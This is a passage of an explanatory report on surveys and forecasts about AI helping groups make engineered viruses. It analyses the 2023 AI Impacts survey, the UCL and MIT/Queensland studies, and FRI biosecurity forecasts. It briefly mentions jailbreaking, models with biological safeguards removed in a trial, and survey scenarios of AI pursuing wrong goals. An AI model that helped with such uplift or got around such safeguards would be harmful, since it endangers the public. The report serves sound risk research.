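# What surveyed machine learning researchers think about AI enabling engineered viruses

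## What did the 2023 survey ask, and what did AI researchers answer?

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for its 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. A random 1,345 of them rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. One scenario was AI letting "dangerous groups make powerful tools (e.g. engineered viruses)", and 73% of this group said it deserves substantial or extreme concern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the full results.

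Most AI systems in use today, including chatbots such as ChatGPT, are built with machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from many examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Machine learning researchers at universities and companies develop or study such programs and publish their findings. They need to know computer science and statistics, but they can be very good at their work without knowing anything about viruses.

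An engineered virus is one whose genetic material people have deliberately designed or altered. Scientists make them for good reasons, such as carrying a working gene into a patient's cells, but the fear is that someone might make a dangerous one and release it. Few people have the knowledge and laboratory skill to do that, which provides some protection. AI could weaken that protection, since a chatbot can explain specialist literature to an untrained person and answer follow-up questions, and other AI programs help biologists with design work. Researchers use the word "misuse" for harm that people deliberately use AI to cause, as opposed to accidents or AI systems acting against their makers' wishes.

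### How AI Impacts found its respondents

AI Impacts started from publication records. It collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at any of six venues, about 21,800 in all. Five of the venues are conferences:

- NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems
- ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning
- ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations
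- AAAI, the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence
- IJCAI, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence

The sixth is a journal, the Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR), though most machine learning research appears at conferences. Katja Grace's October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, written for AI Impacts, ranks NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR at the top of the field and AAAI and IJCAI a little lower. It describes AAAI and IJCAI as covering a wider range of AI topics. Some respondents therefore probably work on AI other than machine learning, though 58% had published at NeurIPS or ICML.

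The team found email addresses for 20,066 of the authors. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the project's own web page, they then put the addresses in random order and split off two pilot groups of 1,003 each. They offered one group $50 to take part and the other nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the $50 offer to everyone, including the unpaid pilot group. People could take the money as a gift card or a prepaid card, or give it to charity. The main invitation went out on October 15, several reminders followed, and the survey closed on October 24.

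Of the 20,066 addresses, 1,607 bounced or failed, leaving 18,459 that worked. The survey counted anyone who answered at least one question as a respondent, which gave 2,778 respondents, a response rate of 15%. Another 492 people opened the survey but answered nothing. Among respondents, 95% reached the end, and the team estimated the median time at 16 minutes.

The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Grace and colleagues kept it vague so that people's opinions about AI's dangers would not affect whether they took part. The 15% who responded may still think differently from the 85% who did not.

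To fit many questions into a short survey, the team sent each respondent down a partly random path, so nobody saw the whole questionnaire and most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents. The block of eleven scenarios went to about half of the 2,778 respondents, and 1,345 answered it. Most of the others never saw the block, since on average 96% of people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Because chance decided who got the block, the 1,345 should closely resemble the full set of respondents. AI Impacts points out that this half rated the scenarios before the survey had mentioned human extinction, so the extinction questions cannot have influenced their answers.

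### The question and the answer scale

Each of these respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve in the next thirty years, which from October 2023 means until 2053. The published chart words the virus item as "AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools (e.g. engineered viruses)". The survey offered four levels of concern:

- no concern
- a little concern
- substantial concern
- extreme concern

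The scale has no neutral midpoint, so every level falls in either the upper or the lower half. Respondents could also answer "I don't understand". Grace and colleagues excluded these answers from the analysis, but there were only 2 to 22 per scenario, too few to change a percentage by much more than a point. The team had tested its new questions beforehand in interviews, where AI researchers and students took the survey and explained aloud what they thought each question meant.

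The 73% figure combines the two highest levels of concern. About 980 people chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for the virus item, and about 360 chose "a little" or "no" concern. None of them gave a probability, and the item mentioned engineered viruses only as an example of a powerful tool, so the figure is not a forecast about viruses.

### How the item ranked among the eleven

Five scenarios stood out when Grace and colleagues combined the top two answers. The last column of the table gives each scenario's place in their chart, which is ordered "from most to least extreme concern", according to its caption.

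| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern | Place by extreme concern |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, e.g. deepfakes | 86% | 1st |
| AI systems manipulate large-scale public opinion trends | 79% | 2nd |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, e.g. engineered viruses | 73% | 5th |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% | 3rd |
| AI systems worsen economic inequality | 71% | 4th |

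The virus item ties for third place on the combined count but drops to fifth on extreme concern alone, behind both authoritarian control and inequality. Since the virus item and authoritarian control have the same combined share, more people must have chosen "substantial" for the virus item. Concern about dangerous groups was about as widespread as concern about authoritarian rulers, but a little milder. It is harder to tell how much milder, because Grace and colleagues show the split between the two answers only as bars in a chart, without percentages. Anyone can compute the difference from the anonymised responses they have put online.

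The other six scenarios, in the chart's order, are:

- biased AI systems making unjust situations worse
- a powerful AI system with wrongly set goals causing a catastrophe
- people interacting less with other humans
- near-full automation of labor leaving most people economically powerless
- AI systems with the wrong goals becoming very powerful and reducing the human role in decisions
- near-full automation making it hard for people to find meaning in their lives

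More than 30% of respondents gave each of these six scenarios one of the top two ratings, and 47% did so for economic powerlessness. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) count six scenarios in the full list that more than half of respondents rated as a substantial or extreme concern, which means that only one of those is among the six discussed here. Respondents could also add their own scenario. Only 115 did, and 75% of them gave it a high rating.

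The survey did not classify its scenarios as misuse or other kinds of harm, but dangerous groups making weapons, authoritarian rulers controlling a population, and most spreading of deepfakes are plainly misuse. Manipulation of public opinion is less clear, since the item does not specify whether anyone is directing the AI systems. The two scenarios about AI systems with the wrong goals ranked seventh and tenth on extreme concern. These researchers were therefore more likely to express extreme concern about people doing harm with AI than about AI doing harm through goals of its own. This does not mean they dismissed the second danger, because every scenario received a high rating from at least a sizeable minority.

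### Sampling error and the tie at 73%

A different random draw of 1,345 people would have given a slightly different percentage. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p among n people is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.73 and n = 1,345, this is 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points, for a range of roughly 70.6% to 75.4%. The margin accounts only for random sampling, not for any difference in views between people who answered the survey and those who ignored it.

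The virus item and authoritarian control both round to 73%, so their shares in the sample differ by less than one point, which is too little to show which worried researchers more. Inequality is two points lower, at 71%. Because the same people rated the virus and inequality scenarios, the margin of error on that gap depends on how many gave a high rating to one and a low rating to the other. If the two answers were unrelated, the margin would be about 3.4 points, well above the gap. People who worry about one AI scenario probably tend to worry about others too, which shrinks the margin, but the gap would exceed it only if fewer than about one respondent in seven had split their ratings this way. That seems low for two such different worries, so it is safest to treat the third, fourth and fifth places as level. The public opinion item, at 79%, is clearly ahead of all three, and false information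 is further ahead still.

### Earlier and later rounds

AI Impacts has run the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, keeping most questions the same to track changes in opinion. The virus item almost certainly first appeared in 2023. Grace and colleagues write that they added questions on "diverse potential risks" that year, and they report no earlier results for the eleven scenarios, though they compare many other answers with those from 2016 and 2022.

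That leaves the 73% without a baseline. The respondents answered less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT, and after two widely signed public letters about the dangers of AI. The survey results don't show whether their concern rose sharply during those months or was already there.

The 2024 round could provide a second set of answers, but its results do not seem to have been published. Grace described them as "coming soon" in the October 2025 FAQ, which is still the newest post listed on the front page of AI Impacts' blog. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field from April 2026, also uses the 2023 round for its most recent figures from the series. The October 2023 answers therefore appear to be the only ones AI Impacts has published on this question, and they predate three years of rapid progress in AI.

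## What does the 73% figure measure, and how far can it be trusted?

The 73% figure is the share of respondents who chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern. As Grace and colleagues point out, a respondent might find a scenario concerning because it is especially likely, because it would be especially disastrous, or both, and the answers don't show which.

Two respondents could both reasonably answer "substantial concern" while disagreeing fiftyfold about how likely AI is to help a dangerous group release an engineered virus by 2053, and about how many people the virus would kill. One might put the chance at 1% but expect ten million deaths. The other might put it at 50% but expect health services to contain the outbreak after 200,000 deaths. Multiplying chance by deaths gives 100,000 expected deaths in both cases.

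Engineered viruses are only an example in the item, so a respondent might have been thinking mainly about other "powerful tools", such as hacking software or armed drones. Anyone concerned about AI-enabled viruses should also be concerned about the wider category, so if people answered consistently, the share concerned about viruses in particular is at most 73%.

The thirty-year window can also hide disagreement about timing, since someone who expected trouble in 2025 and someone who expected it in 2050 could give the same answer. They may also have pictured very different AI. Elsewhere in the survey, the respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. That is six years before the window ends, so many respondents were probably considering more advanced AI than the chatbots of 2023.

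Respondents rated how much concern the scenario *deserves*. A researcher who expects safeguards to work could still answer "substantial", because safeguards only work if people take the danger seriously. The 73% is best read as the share of respondents who think the problem deserves serious attention, which is a weaker claim than expecting an attack.

### Who answered, and who did not

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who do not. It could be large here, because only 15% of the researchers with working email addresses responded. If x is the share of non-respondents who would have expressed substantial or extreme concern, the share among everyone invited is:

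0.15 × 73% + 0.85 × x

The first term is about 11%, so a majority of everyone invited would be concerned only if x is at least 46%. The survey cannot rule out a lower value, since non-respondents gave no answers.

At the 46% threshold, unconcerned researchers would be half as common among respondents (27%) as among non-respondents (54%). Grace and colleagues looked for gaps between the two groups by comparing random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, using public information about their careers. The largest gap they found was for people working in industry, who were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. If unconcerned researchers were underrepresented to the same degree, the true figure would be about 58%. The gap would have to be somewhat larger than any the team measured to eliminate the majority, but a much smaller one could change the 73% figure by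 several points.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in the October 2025 FAQ for AI Impacts that the vague invitation gave people little chance to decide whether to take part based on their opinions, and that the $50 payment gave them a reason to take part whatever their views. The invitation showed the team's names and affiliations and linked to earlier surveys, so recipients could have found out more, but Grace doubts that many did. In 2022 she tried different combinations of affiliations and logos and saw no systematic effect on response rates, although she says this was not a careful experiment.

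She also points out that about 95% of respondents finished the survey. If unconcerned researchers disliked this kind of survey enough to avoid it, some of them should also have quit when they reached the questions about risk, but very few people did. This argument is reasonable but indirect, because people who quit a survey may differ from those who ignore the email. Another 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. Counting all of them as unconcerned respondents would only lower the 73% to 62%.

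Grace agrees that people with a special interest in AI risk are probably more likely to take part. Her most direct check was to look at respondents who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5%, the same as for the whole group, so that median cannot be due to people with a special interest in AI risk.

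This check was on the extinction questions, and nobody appears to have published the same check on the virus item. The result may not carry over, because the 73% is the share of respondents above a certain level, and such a share can change while the median stays the same. The published figures allow a rough substitute. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of such machines. Even if all of them gave the virus item a high rating, about 70% of the other respondents would have done so too. Highly engaged respondents therefore cannot account for much of the 73%, although this calculation cannot show what people who never replied think.

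A response rate of 15% is ordinary for a survey this large. Grace and colleagues cite Michael Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median rate was 26% but the rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people appeared to be around 10%. The sample could still be biased, and Grace lists non-response bias among the survey's limitations. She suggests testing for this by paying some people much more than $50 to respond and seeing whether the answers change.

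### The effect of wording and order

The survey shows some very large framing effects, which are changes in answers caused by the wording or order of the questions. The forecast of a 50% chance by 2047 came from asking when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. When the team asked other respondents about every *occupation*, the forecast was 2116. On the "every task" question, people who named a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while people who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

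Grace and colleagues report only one wording of the virus item, so its sensitivity to wording can't be measured this way. The answers may be less sensitive than the forecasts, since choosing among four levels of concern is easier than dating distant events. The team did test the wording of one question with verbal answers, about how much society should prioritize AI safety research. Showing half of the respondents an extra example of such research made no detectable difference. But that question already had four examples, while the virus item has only one, "engineered viruses". Replacing it with a milder example, or leaving it out, could well change the result.

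The answer scale could also affect the figure. It has no midpoint, so respondents with moderate concern had to round up or down, and the 73% includes everyone who rounded up.

The 2023 survey presented eleven scenarios, all of them bad, to people who might never have thought of them, and respondents could rate all eleven as extreme. It therefore measured whether people take a worry seriously once someone raises it. *What are AI researchers worried about?*, by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL), instead asked people to name the one thing about AI that most worried them, which finds the worry that comes to mind first. A scenario could easily score high in the 2023 survey even if very few people would name it in answer to an open question.

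The scale and the list affect all eleven scenarios, so they distort comparisons between scenarios less than they distort any single percentage. The virus item's large lead over economic powerlessness, which scored 47%, is therefore more reliable than the 73% figure itself. But some scenarios are worded more forcefully than others, and it is hard to express no concern about "dangerous groups" getting "powerful tools".

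Question order is less of a problem, since the people behind the 73% rated the scenarios before the survey mentioned extinction.

### Published criticisms

Most of the published criticism is about the extinction questions, which attracted the headlines when the preprint came out in January 2024. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, said he regretted taking part. He objected that the survey encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how or when it would happen or what the AI could do. He thinks such vague ideas distract from more urgent problems that already exist. Grace replied that at least one survey should cover whether AI researchers believe in existential risk, and that the different concerns are together a reason to be careful.

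Van Erven's objection applies less to the virus item, because it names a mechanism, people using AI to make something dangerous. The item is still vague about which groups, which tools and how capable the AI is. As for distraction, the same list includes biased AI systems, inequality and false information, which are much closer to the problems he wants people to discuss.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some questions required respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. The virus question does not include that assumption, but his other objection applies to it. He doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and the survey did not require them to justify their answers.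 He would prefer to fund research that assesses each risk and benefit properly.

Grace largely accepts this. In the AI Impacts FAQ she calls the forecasts rough estimates, and says it is often better to study the issue further than to act on the exact numbers. She defends the survey by arguing that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. That is a good reason to run the survey, but a quick answer to one of eleven items is still not a risk assessment.

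Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, raised two points about the sample that also apply to the virus question. She said that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Including them might change the 73%, but it is hard to guess in which direction. She also said that busy senior people ignore survey emails, so the respondents are probably more junior. The survey data support this second point, because authors with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average. Grace and colleagues answer that seniority made little difference to opinion, but they again rely on a different question, in which 59% of respondents with over 1,000 citations gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents.

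Other critics questioned the survey's funding. Some of its funders support effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has become increasingly focused on existential risk from AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, told Scientific American that this focus makes some people in AI uncomfortable. Grace answers that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money raised for the survey pays respondents, which reduces bias. Funders' interests could in principle have influenced which eleven scenarios the survey included, but they would not explain why respondents rated some so much higher than others.

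O’Donovan and colleagues at UCL raise a more basic objection. They argue that the 2023 survey treated AI researchers as people with "privileged access to relevant knowledge" and asked them to predict the future. They think this emphasis on prediction and probability hides the field's diversity and uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They direct readers to Grace's FAQ for a response, where she argues that researchers' guesses are worth hearing even if they are unreliable, because people have often claimed that nobody working in AI is worried about existential risk, and the survey shows that this is false.

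The virus item asked for a level of concern and let people add their own scenarios, so the complaint about probabilities does not apply to it. The complaint about privileged knowledge applies more strongly to this item than to almost any other in the survey, because so much of the subject lies outside AI.

### What AI researchers know about viruses

To judge the virus item well, a person has to know how much AI systems are likely to help and whether that help would be enough. AI researchers are well placed to judge the first. The second depends on how hard the laboratory work is, how many groups want to attempt it and how well health services would cope with an outbreak, and publishing at a machine learning conference doesn't show that someone knows about any of these. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents may lack expertise in "non-technical factors" that affect the future of AI.

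They also warn that experts often forecast poorly even within their own subjects, and they take the framing effects and the wide disagreement among respondents as signs that this group is no exception. They note that averaging many rough guesses can give a fairly accurate result, but this works only to the extent that people's mistakes cancel out. If most AI researchers overestimate how easy it is to make a virus because they have never worked in a laboratory, or if most underestimate it, surveying more of them will not correct the error.

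The respondents seem well aware of this kind of problem when outsiders talk about AI. Of the 671 asked, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstanding AI research. Virologists might feel the same way about AI researchers' views on viruses.

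## What do other surveys of AI researchers say about misuse?

Since the 2023 survey, two other teams have asked large groups of AI researchers or AI risk experts what worries them. Misuse ranked at or near the top both times, but neither team asked about engineered viruses separately. The UCL team asked people to name one worry in their own words, and 10.6% of the answers were about malicious use of AI. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland asked AI risk experts to choose up to three worries from a list of 24, and 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks. Both figures are far below the 73% in the 2023 survey, and much of the gap probably comes from the form of the questions.

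### The University College London survey

O'Donovan and colleagues found their respondents through arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before a journal or conference has accepted them. They collected 43,325 papers from January 2020 to February 2024 in four categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. The papers had 165,226 authors, and they emailed a random sample of 99,516. This group is broader than the researchers who published at the 2023 survey's six venues. It includes scientists from other fields who use AI tools and social scientists who study AI, although 75% of respondents said their job mostly involves AI.

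The survey ran from June 20 to July 22, 2024, and the team offered no payment. People started 7,595 surveys and finished 5,318, and the team analysed the 4,260 complete responses that included a "yes" on the consent form. The published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started. Only about 5% of the people invited finished, compared with about 14% in the 2023 survey, so non-response bias could be larger. O'Donovan and colleagues expect some bias, since people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be perfectly typical of the field.

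In total, 3,718 people wrote answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team tried sorting the answers with software but found the results unhelpful, so they sorted them by hand. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and drafted 65 categories. The team then reduced these to 51 and assigned each answer to up to three of them.

Malicious use came first, with 10.6% of answers, or about 394 people. The team defines it as intentional use for harm by criminals or members of the public, which is close to what "misuse" usually means in discussions of AI risk. They use "misuse" for incorrect or inappropriate use of AI, which came second with 9.9%. Misinformation followed with 8.8% and the effect on jobs with 7.1%, while existential risk had 3.4%. The margin of error on the top two figures is about one percentage point, so a different sample could easily reverse their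 order.

"Malicious use" and "misuse" are hard to separate in practice. The team's sample answer for "misuse" describes a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds deliberate. Karanam, the main coder, says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few of the people who worried about misuse named a specific use. That often left it unclear who they had in mind, or whether they were thinking of intentional harm.

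The two categories add up to 20.5%, which is the upper limit for their combined share. The true share is probably only a little lower, because few answers seem to have fallen into both. Malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to about 27%, and the team reports that nearly 25% of answers fell into at least one of the four. Therefore, probably between a tenth and a fifth of people worried mainly about deliberate harm, plus some of those who wrote about misinformation, manipulation or fraud.

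None of the published categories is about weapons or biology. The team could have filed an answer about engineered viruses under malicious use, or under existential risk, which they define as covering "catastrophic or irreversible harm". They print one sample answer for each category, and none mentions a virus or a biological weapon. The public record for the first version of the team's report, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), contains one document and no separate file of answers. Anyone with the full set of answers could quickly count how many people mentioned biological weapons. The number is probably small, because people rarely named any specific use.

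### Why 11% and 73% do not conflict

The UCL survey also shows how much the form of a question matters. In an open question, respondents wrote down their one main worry. They also ticked possible negative effects of AI on a list that the team had borrowed from a survey of the British public. Tech Brew (2025), a technology news site, reported the top results from the list, and the table shows them beside the closest categories from the open question.

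| Worry | Ticked on the list | Named as the main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77% | 8.8% |
| Use of personal data without consent | 65% | 4.0% (privacy) |
| Cybercrime | 59% | 1.2% (security) and 0.9% (fraud) |

Misinformation scored almost nine times as high on the list as in the open question, although largely the same people answered both. The cybercrime comparison is rougher, because some answers about cybercrime may have been counted as malicious use. The 73% in the 2023 survey is about seven times the 10.6% in the UCL survey, so the difference in format alone could explain the whole gap.

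The main reason is that people can tick or rate as many worries as they like, but can name only one as their greatest. In the 2023 survey, the shares for the five highest-ranked scenarios add up to 382%, so the average respondent gave a high rating to nearly four of them. Adding the minimum shares that Grace and colleagues report for the rest brings the average to about six of the eleven. In the UCL survey, the published shares for all categories add up to only about 137%, or 1.4 categories per answer.

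Suppose that each person who gave the virus item a high rating had six serious worries and picked one at random as the greatest. One in six of them would pick AI helping dangerous groups, which is about 12% of all respondents. This is close to 10.6% partly by luck, since UCL's respondents could name anything and "malicious use" covers much more than weapons. But the example shows that a worry can be very common even if few people rank it first.

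UCL's respondents also had to think of a worry themselves, and the question gave no time frame, so they may have thought first of problems they could already see.

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3.4% figure for existential risk as a corrective to the emphasis on long-term, speculative risks. The figure is good evidence that few researchers put extinction first, but it doesn't show how many take it seriously. Someone who named job losses could still do so, just as someone who named misinformation could take engineered viruses seriously.

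Despite these concerns about misuse, 54% of researchers in the UCL survey said that AI has more benefits than risks, and only 9% said the opposite.

### The 2026 Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the study from MIT and Queensland, surveyed a different kind of expert. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing one another's answers and reasons. In September 2025 the experts rated 24 risks and could explain their ratings in writing. In October, and again in November, they saw charts of everyone's ratings from the previous round, along with the anonymous comments, and could change their own ratings. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds.

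People qualified if they had worked for at least two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI research lab or a government AI agency, or had made at least three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Of the 227 whose type of employer appears in the results, 102 worked at universities, 54 at other research organisations, 12 in government and 9 at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. The remaining 50 worked for other companies and organisations.

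Saeri and colleagues do not say how many panel members were technical researchers. MIT Sloan's press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), describes a mix of AI researchers, policy advisors, technologists and governance specialists. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's project web page, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also mentions risk managers from banks and other large companies. The two most common areas of expertise were "lack of transparency or interpretability", with 163 people, and "governance failure", with 155. The first could include both engineers who study the inside of AI models and lawyers who work on disclosure rules. The results are the views of people who specialise in AI risk, only some of whom build or study AI systems.

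These people may also be more worried than experts in general because they volunteered for a survey about AI risks, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. The team invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them took part. Others signed up through a public form or came through professional networks.

Each panel member could choose up to three of 24 risks that most concerned them over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by centralisation of power with 23.5% and large-scale disinformation and influence with 22.1%. If everyone had chosen three risks at random, each risk would have received about 12.5%, so weapons and cyberattacks received about twice the share expected by chance. Nearly three-quarters of the panel did not choose that category, but 26.8% is a large minority for a question that allows only three choices,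 and it conflicts with the 73% no more than the UCL result does.

### Where the 21% comes from

The panel also estimated how much harm each risk would do by late 2030. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about. For weapons and cyberattacks that was 84 people, so the figures rest on 84 answers at most. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and did this for two scenarios:

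- **Business as usual:** organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no further measures against AI risks.
- **Pragmatic mitigations:** organisations and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

The average probability of catastrophic harm was 21.0% under business as usual (95% interval 15.1% to 27.5%) and 12% with pragmatic mitigations. The team kept its description of the mitigation scenario short and acknowledges that experts may have imagined quite different policies.

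The interval shows how much the average might change with a different set of similar experts, not whether the experts are right. Its width also gives an estimate of how much they disagreed. The interval is 12.4 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points and, with 84 answers, a standard deviation of about 29 points (3.2 × √84). Because no answer can be below zero, a spread this large around an average of 21% means that many experts gave low probabilities and a minority gave very high ones. For example, the average and spread would be about the same if three-quarters of the experts had said 4% and the rest 72%. The typical expert therefore probably gave a figure well below 21%.

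Saeri and colleagues warn that the averages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated estimates of how often such things happen. They chose specialists because generalist forecasters would lack the knowledge to compare 24 technical risks, but note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

### What the 21% cannot say about viruses

The category "weapons and cyberattacks" covers malicious software, autonomous weapons, explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It includes national weapons programmes as well as individuals misusing ordinary AI tools, whereas the 2023 item was about "dangerous groups". An expert could give the category a high rating while thinking AI will make no difference to biological weapons.

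Many of them seem to have been thinking mainly about cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues publish five comments on this category, chosen partly for being representative. Four are about cyberattacks or cybercrime, and the fifth mentions biology and chemistry only in passing. Biology comes up more often under a separate category, "dangerous capabilities", which covers AI systems with abilities that could cause mass harm, whether through misuse, accident or the system's own goals. Four of the five comments there mention biological threats or bioengineering. That category had almost the same average, 21.5% under business as usual and 12% with mitigations. The team says that AI help with making a bioweapon could plausibly belong in both categories.

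In a comment on a third category, AI systems that pursue goals of their own, one expert imagines an AI system with access to a laboratory creating a deadly virus by mistake while trying to solve a human problem. Worry about viruses is spread across at least three of the study's 24 risks, so readers can't separate it out from the averages.

The definition of "catastrophic" is also a problem because it covers different kinds of harm: more than a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion, or damage to democracy or privacy on a comparable scale. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some AI risks already cause more damage than that each year.

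A cyberattack could reach the higher threshold without killing anyone, and at least one expert thought this was already happening. The expert justified a severity rating by arguing that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year. Since $20 billion a year is $100 billion over five years, this expert seems to have counted the accumulated cost of cybercrime as a catastrophe. If several others did the same, they could account for many of the high answers that raise the average.

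If the experts counted every deliberate biological attack in the weapons and cyberattacks category, and answered consistently, they would give a catastrophe caused by such an attack an average probability of at most 21%, and possibly almost zero.

### How the press reported it

News coverage drew on both scenarios. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, an article about the fear of an AI-assisted pathogen, reported that with mitigations there is a 12% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities and "another 12%" from weapons and mass harm. It then added that the chances exceed 20% without mitigations. PPC Land, a marketing news site, highlighted the business-as-usual finding that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, only five risks stay above 10%.

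Both reports gave the numbers correctly, but readers of the Axios article could easily misread them. They might add the two 12% figures together, which the MIT Sloan press release warns against because the categories overlap. Because the article is about pandemics, they might also take 12% as the chance of a deadly pandemic, which the experts never estimated.

### Other surveys

O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise three other recent surveys: one of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, one of 1,013 AI experts by the Pew Research Center, and one of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Their summary covers questions about general benefits and risks, regulation and the prospects for human-level AI, but mentions no results on weapons or viruses. Of the three surveys with detailed results on misuse, only the 2023 survey named engineered viruses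 in the question, and only as an example.

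## What do biosecurity experts expect, and do they disagree with AI researchers?

No published study appears to have asked AI researchers and biosecurity experts the same question about engineered viruses, so nobody can compare their views directly. The best evidence on biosecurity experts' views is a set of forecasts. In the largest study, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities. These forecasts are compatible with the strong concern that 73% of AI researchers expressed in 2023, because a small yearly risk adds up over thirty years. People disagree more clearly about whether making a virus still takes laboratory skill that AI cannot supply, and biologists are on both sides.

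### The 2025 forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) polled 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The polling ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 0.3% probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. That estimate covers laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks, whether or not AI is involved.

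Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. The group included heads of leading molecular biology laboratories, researchers at biosecurity think tanks and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity.

The experts also gave conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume a stated event has happened. FRI gave them thirteen assumptions about what large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could do by early 2026. One was that AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Seth Donoughe, a co-author of the study, told TIME that safety experts had long seen this kind of troubleshooting as a major obstacle for terrorist groups.

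The median expert thought the yearly risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the top team. Some of the other assumptions raised the forecast by a similar amount. The superforecasters' results were similar, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study.

The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may partly reflect other advances the experts expected in AI. If AI passed a hard virology test by early 2026, it would probably be improving quickly in other ways too.

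They thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. In one scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, and the median forecast was 1.25% a year. FRI then asked the experts to assume two further measures:

- AI companies keep their most advanced models closed, so that nobody can download them, and protect them against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules.
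- The law requires companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and what they are ordering.

With both measures in place, the median fell to 0.4%, which removes about nine-tenths of the increase. TIME reported that when the study came out in July 2025, no law required these companies to screen orders.

### AI passed the virology test early

Most participants expected AI to match the top team only after 2030. FRI worked with SecureBio, a nonprofit that tries to prevent pandemics, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025, about two months after the polling ended. FRI thinks AI had probably also reached another of its thirteen thresholds, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

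The experts therefore badly underestimated how quickly AI would get better at answering questions about their field. The superforecasters made the same mistake, so a background in biology does not fully explain it.

TIME's headline, "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict", combines a forecast about a hypothetical situation with the later discovery that the situation was real. The experts had not yet had a chance to say whether the test result changed their minds, and people do not always change their minds as much as they expect to.

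### The laboratory trial

Answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it. In 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised controlled trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. Everyone had the materials, minimal instructions and internet access. About half, chosen at random, could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

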